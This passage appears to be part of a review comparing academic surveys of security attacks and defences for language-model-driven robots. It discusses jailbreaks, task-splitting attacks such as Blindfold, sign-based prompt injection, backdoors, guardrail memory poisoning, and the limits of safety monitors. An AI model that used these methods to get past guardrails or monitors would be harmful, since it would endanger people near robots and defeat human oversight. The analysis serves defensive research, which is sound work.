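None of the five attacks in the Hong Kong comparison adapts to the guardrail. RoboPAIR revises its request based on the planner's responses, and POEX prepares its added text on a different model. An attacker who could see which requests the guardrail stopped would probably succeed more often, so the measured success rates are closer to a minimum than to a worst case.

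RoboGuard's developers tested it against adaptive attacks. The rate of unsafe execution rose from 2.5% when the attacker knew least about the guardrail to 5.2% when the attacker knew most. This small increase is encouraging, but the tests used the developers' own rules and scenes, where RoboGuard already performed well. No one is known to have repeated the tests on the household tasks, where ordinary attacks succeed far more often.

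RoboSafe's developers tested it against only one jailbreak, the fictional framing from BadRobot, which targets the planner. Agents using the guardrail carried out 5.22% of the hazardous instructions framed this way, and *RoboSafe* attributes the low rate to a check that doesn't depend on the jailbreak prompt. As the paper describes it, however, the guardrail uses the instruction to search its memory and to work out which steps must follow which, so an attacker might be able to mislead it through the same text.

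RoboSafe's memory may be another weakness. The system adds new cases as it runs if their conditions execute without errors, but a condition can execute without errors and still contain a wrong judgement. A user who got one dangerous action approved might make similar actions easier to approve later. The published tests don't cover this possibility, which would require following one robot over many tasks.

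## What the surveys count and how they classify attacks

Attacks on a robot's memory, like the possible one on RoboSafe, are among the least studied. Liu and colleagues in Wuhan collected research up to 15 August 2026 and list 58 attacks, two of which target memory or other background text that a planner consults. Such counts depend on which papers a survey includes and how it classifies them, and the main surveys differ on both.

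### Which papers got in

The largest survey, which Li and colleagues led from Fudan University and released in May 2026, covers more than 500 papers. They deliberately included general research on vision and language models where it seemed relevant to robots, so the total doesn't mean they found nine times as many attacks on language-model robots. One of their tables lists more than two dozen attacks on visual perception, going back to 2017, all against components such as object detectors, trackers and image encoders.

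Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) were more selective in their survey, *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"). They began with 290 candidate papers, kept 118 after reading the full texts, and classified 96, including work on defences and privacy. They went through each paper twice, and at least two authors discussed the unclear cases.

Huang and colleagues in Sydney searched academic databases with combinations of terms for models, robots and security, then followed up references. They don't give the number of papers when describing the search. They cover only attacks on the language model that does the planning, so they exclude adversarial patches and ordinary robot hacking, such as exploiting the Bluetooth flaws in Unitree's robots.

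Liu and colleagues took many of their papers from two earlier surveys, *SoK* and the April 2026 survey of VLA safety by Li, Yin and colleagues, and then added newer work. They don't report their search terms or how many papers they rejected. Of the 23 attacks that Gong and colleagues list against the foundation model itself, 22 also appear in the Wuhan list. When these two lists agree about which attacks are well studied, it is partly because they include the same papers.

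Xing and colleagues published their survey of embodied AI in February 2025, when there was much less to cover. Only seven of the 58 attacks in the Wuhan list date from before 2025, and all 25 attacks on VLAs date from 2025 or 2026. Huang and colleagues describe the survey as a system-level overview of hardware and software risks, and Gong and colleagues' comparison lists it as covering language and vision-language models but not VLAs.

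The list makes the field's growth look somewhat more sudden than it was. It dates five attacks to 2024 and 21 to 2025, but at least four of the 21, including RoboPAIR and BALD, first came out in 2024. Moving those four gives nine for 2024 and 17 for 2025.

### More labels than papers

Liu and colleagues divide a robot system into 12 parts that an attacker might target, and label each paper with every part it concerns.

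| Part of the system | Attacks | Defences |
|---|---|---|
| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Context and memory | 2 | 2 |
| Signs and other meaningful objects in the room | 10 | 5 |
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 20 |
| World state | 4 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
| Action interfaces | 29 | 46 |
| Middleware and network | 6 | 2 |
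| Messages between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Execution control | 5 | 18 |

The attack column adds up to 149 because papers have between two and three labels on average. For example, a backdoor triggered by a blue mug counts under the model, perception and action interfaces.

From these totals, Liu and colleagues conclude that attack research has two peaks, at perception and at action interfaces. The second peak mostly shows where attacks end up. Of the 29 attacks labelled under action interfaces, 28 also have a label from an earlier point in the control loop, such as a corrupted model or a user's instruction. In the remaining one, the attacker tampers with network messages. Under the survey's own rule, which assigns each attack to the first part it corrupts, action interfaces would go from tying for the most attacks to having almost none. Perception would keep 14 of its 29 attacks, about as many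 as corrupted models and user instructions would each have.

The defence counts also need careful reading. Three quarters of the defences concern action interfaces, and execution control has 18 defences against five attacks. Liu and colleagues suggest that engineers prefer to place a last barrier just before the robot moves because they can't fully trust the model. That is probably part of the explanation, but the defence count also includes more work from neighbouring topics, which supply 22 of the 61 defence papers and three of the 58 attack papers. At least seven of the 18 execution defences detect or repair ordinary failures, such as a missed grasp, and their designers had no attacker in mind, so the ratio overstates the protection against deliberate attack.

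The world-state category appears to have eight defences, twice as many as it has attacks. But Liu and colleagues point out that researchers more often use the world state to judge whether a plan is safe than study how someone could corrupt it. RoboGuard, one of the eight defences, relies on a record of the world state.

### One sign in three schemes

Three of the surveys include Burbano and colleagues' attack, in which printed signs made a drone land on the wrong roof, and each puts it in a different category.

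| Survey | Where the sign belongs | What this brings out | What it obscures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Meaningful objects in the room, with further labels for perception and planning | The camera worked, but the planner gave the text too much authority | The sign also adds to the total for perception attacks |
| Gong and colleagues | The foundation model, under visual manipulation | The weakness lies in the model, not in the robot's hardware | Reading a sign correctly and misreading a patched image look like the same fault |
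| Ma and colleagues | Attacks on the consistency between vision and language | Something the robot sees can override what its user asked for | Text on a wall, a very similar attack, belongs to another class |

The Wuhan scheme is the most useful for choosing a remedy because its entry rule separates signs from patches. But the totals obscure this distinction because eight of the ten attacks that use signs or other meaningful objects also count as perception attacks.

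Burbano and colleagues' signs fit two of Gong and colleagues' categories. Gong and colleagues define prompt injection to include text that a robot perceives in the scene, but they classify the signs as visual manipulation, alongside adversarial patches. They also record the attacker's access as "None", their label for attacks that don't need to assume access to the system. But Burbano and colleagues' attacker tests signs on the same model beforehand, so the attack requires at least "black-box" access.

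Ma and colleagues from Shandong University put the signs in a different class from the wall texts that Li, Kang and colleagues tested, which they class as attacks on the interaction between agent and environment. The attacks differ in that the wall text was the robot's only request, but in both cases the robot reads the words correctly and obeys someone it should not. Someone who looked up only one of the two classes would miss relevant research in the other.

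The remaining surveys use broader categories. Huang and colleagues in Sydney sort attacks by method into jailbreaks, backdoors and prompt injection. A sign would most naturally count as prompt injection, but so would a planted document, which calls for a different defence. According to Liu and colleagues, the VLA survey separates attacks during training from attacks on a running robot. That division would group the sign with patches and jailbreaks.

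Li and colleagues at Fudan classify threats by what a robot can do. A face-recognition gate is exposed only to attacks on perception, a museum guide that talks to visitors is also exposed to attacks on its reasoning, and an agent with memory and tools is exposed to all the other kinds too. This helps a buyer see which threats apply to a product. It is less helpful for classifying an attack that uses a sign, because the robot takes in the sign through perception but the harm occurs in planning.

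### Where divided tasks belong

None of the three schemes in the table has a category for attacks that divide a harmful task into innocent-looking steps. Blindfold, the automated attack that does this, is therefore classified under categories that don't fit it well.

Liu and colleagues label Blindfold as an attack on internal reasoning, task planning and action interfaces, but not on user instructions. Yet its attacker speaks or types to the robot like any other user. Under the survey's rules for difficult cases, the first test is whether the malicious information came through the user's own channel, and questions about reasoning or planning come later. By that test, Blindfold belongs with BadRobot and RoboPAIR. A reader who relied on the published labels might work on the planner's internals and overlook who is allowed to give the robot orders.

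Gong and colleagues also separate Blindfold from other jailbreaks. They classify BadRobot, RoboPAIR and POEX as attacks on the foundation model, and Blindfold as an attack on the embodied system, because its harmful purpose passes the language check and appears only when the robot plans and acts. This distinction shows how a divided task differs from the other attacks, but it obscures how much they have in common. All four begin with words to the planner, so a planner that refused more reliably would help against each.

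Ma and colleagues have a class called "Adversarial Optimization and Instruction Decomposition". It contains EIRAD and another attack that changes the wording of a request, but despite the class's name, neither splits a task to conceal its purpose.

The surveys mostly leave the problem behind divided-task attacks to future research. Gong and colleagues call for monitors that check whether a long task still serves its original intent, since small, harmless-looking changes can add up. Liu and colleagues ask which safety guarantees still hold when information passes from one defence to the next. Both questions are relevant to divided tasks, but neither survey counts the papers that study them, so we can't tell from the totals how much attention this kind of attack has received.

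### Flawed models or mismatched parts

The title of Ma and colleagues' survey asks whether language models, the flaws of older computer-controlled machines or something else breaks the security of embodied AI. They argue that the first two explanations are insufficient and that many failures come from mismatches between parts that each work as intended. They express this as three choices:

g* = arg max U(g | x)

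τ* = arg min J₁(τ | g*, ŝ)

u* = arg min J₂(u | τ*, ŝ)

The language model chooses the goal g* that best fits the instruction x. Motion-planning software then finds the path τ* that minimises the objective J₁, given that goal and the estimated state of the world ŝ. The controller selects the motor commands u* that follow the path while minimising a second objective, J₂. The result can be dangerous even when each part finds its best answer, because their objectives rarely include physical risk.

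Suppose a user asks a robot to fetch a glass quickly. The language model picks the right glass but passes on only an object and a destination, though it may well have had information that glass is fragile. To minimise time, the motion software sets an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared, which the controller delivers exactly. If the gripper can hold the glass only up to 3.5, the glass slips and breaks. Ma and colleagues conclude that a controller can't correct a mistake in the goal, and that safety rules have to carry across all the layers.

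Li and colleagues at Fudan object that this argument lacks a classification of attacks and defences by component. That is only partly fair, since Ma and colleagues do sort attacks in detail. A bigger problem is that much of Ma and colleagues' evidence for mismatches concerns accidents. For example, they cite EARBench, a benchmark on which language-model planners wrote coherent plans that contained serious physical hazards. Such results show that a robot is fragile, but not whether attackers succeed because of mismatches or because of a weak model.

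Asking which repair would have stopped a failure is more informative. In the DESPITE tests, the model was at fault because it wrote dangerous plans from complete and true descriptions of the scene. Forged state reports would mislead even a planner with perfect judgement, so the repair has to come from outside the model. Signs fall between these cases, because developers could train the model to distrust them or build the system so that it never treats text from a sign as an order.

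Ma and colleagues are therefore right that flaws in language models don't explain everything, but mismatches don't explain everything either. The cause also matters after an attack. Gong and colleagues point out that a monitor that blocks an unsafe movement leaves a poisoned model in place, and the model may command the same movement again in the next task. They recommend monitors that fail in different ways from the system they monitor, because a monitor built on a language model may be vulnerable to the same jailbreak as the planner.

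### Ratings in place of success rates

Some papers count accepted requests as successful attacks and others count failed tasks, so listing their success rates side by side could mislead readers. Liu and colleagues avoid this by leaving the main result they recorded for each paper out of their published tables. Gong and colleagues instead rate each attack's efficacy as high, medium or low, and warn that the ratings are not comparable scores.

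The ratings barely distinguish between the 23 attacks on the foundation model, since 20 are rated high and none is rated low. High ratings also refer to different kinds of results. RoboPAIR, Burbano and colleagues' signs and the BadVLA backdoor are all rated high, but the RoboPAIR experiments measured whether a system carried out or planned a harmful request, the sign experiments measured whether a model gave the attacker's chosen answer, and the BadVLA experiments measured whether a robot failed its task.

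Each rating also reflects the conditions a paper's own authors chose. Gong and colleagues give a high rating to the training method introduced with the EDPA patch attack, but in Zhang and colleagues' later tests it did little against a different attack.

### Shared conclusions and gaps

The surveys agree that a planner can give a harmful answer without the robot acting on it, and that tests should follow an attack through to its physical result. Gong and colleagues propose measuring every attack at four levels: the text, the plan, a simulation and a real robot. Liu and colleagues want tests of defences to also report false alarms, delays and any loss of performance on ordinary tasks. The Hong Kong comparison of six guardrails, which appeared after both surveys, did much of this in simulation.

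The surveys identify different gaps depending on their scope. Liu and colleagues name memory, world state, networks and communication between robots. They worry about memory because injected text normally stops working once it disappears from the input, but a robot that stores it as experience may retrieve it in many later tasks. They also note that large models are too slow to check every movement, so they suggest running fast geometric checks in every control cycle and having a language model review the robot's behaviour less often.

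Gong and colleagues add world models, which simulate environments for training and planning and could be poisoned by an attacker. They also point out that investigators need to know what a robot saw and decided before an accident, but a complete log from someone's home threatens privacy. Li and colleagues at Fudan emphasise systems that combine several senses, planning under jailbreaks, and whether people can trust robots in open-ended situations.

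Liu and colleagues state that their counts measure academic attention, so the number of papers on a topic does not necessarily reflect how serious the security risk is. They suspect that perception and action attract so many papers partly because they are easy to measure on existing benchmarks. Only about 16 of their 58 attack entries name a real robot as part of the test, though several others mention physical trials of some kind.

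The survey's figures for networks show how poorly research attention can match risk. Middleware and network attacks make up six of the 58 records, and only two of the 61 defences address them. These counts are low partly because the survey includes conventional robot security only as an extension of its main subject. Yet the flaws that gave researchers full control of Unitree's commercial robots in 2025 and 2026 were mostly in wireless connections and cloud services.
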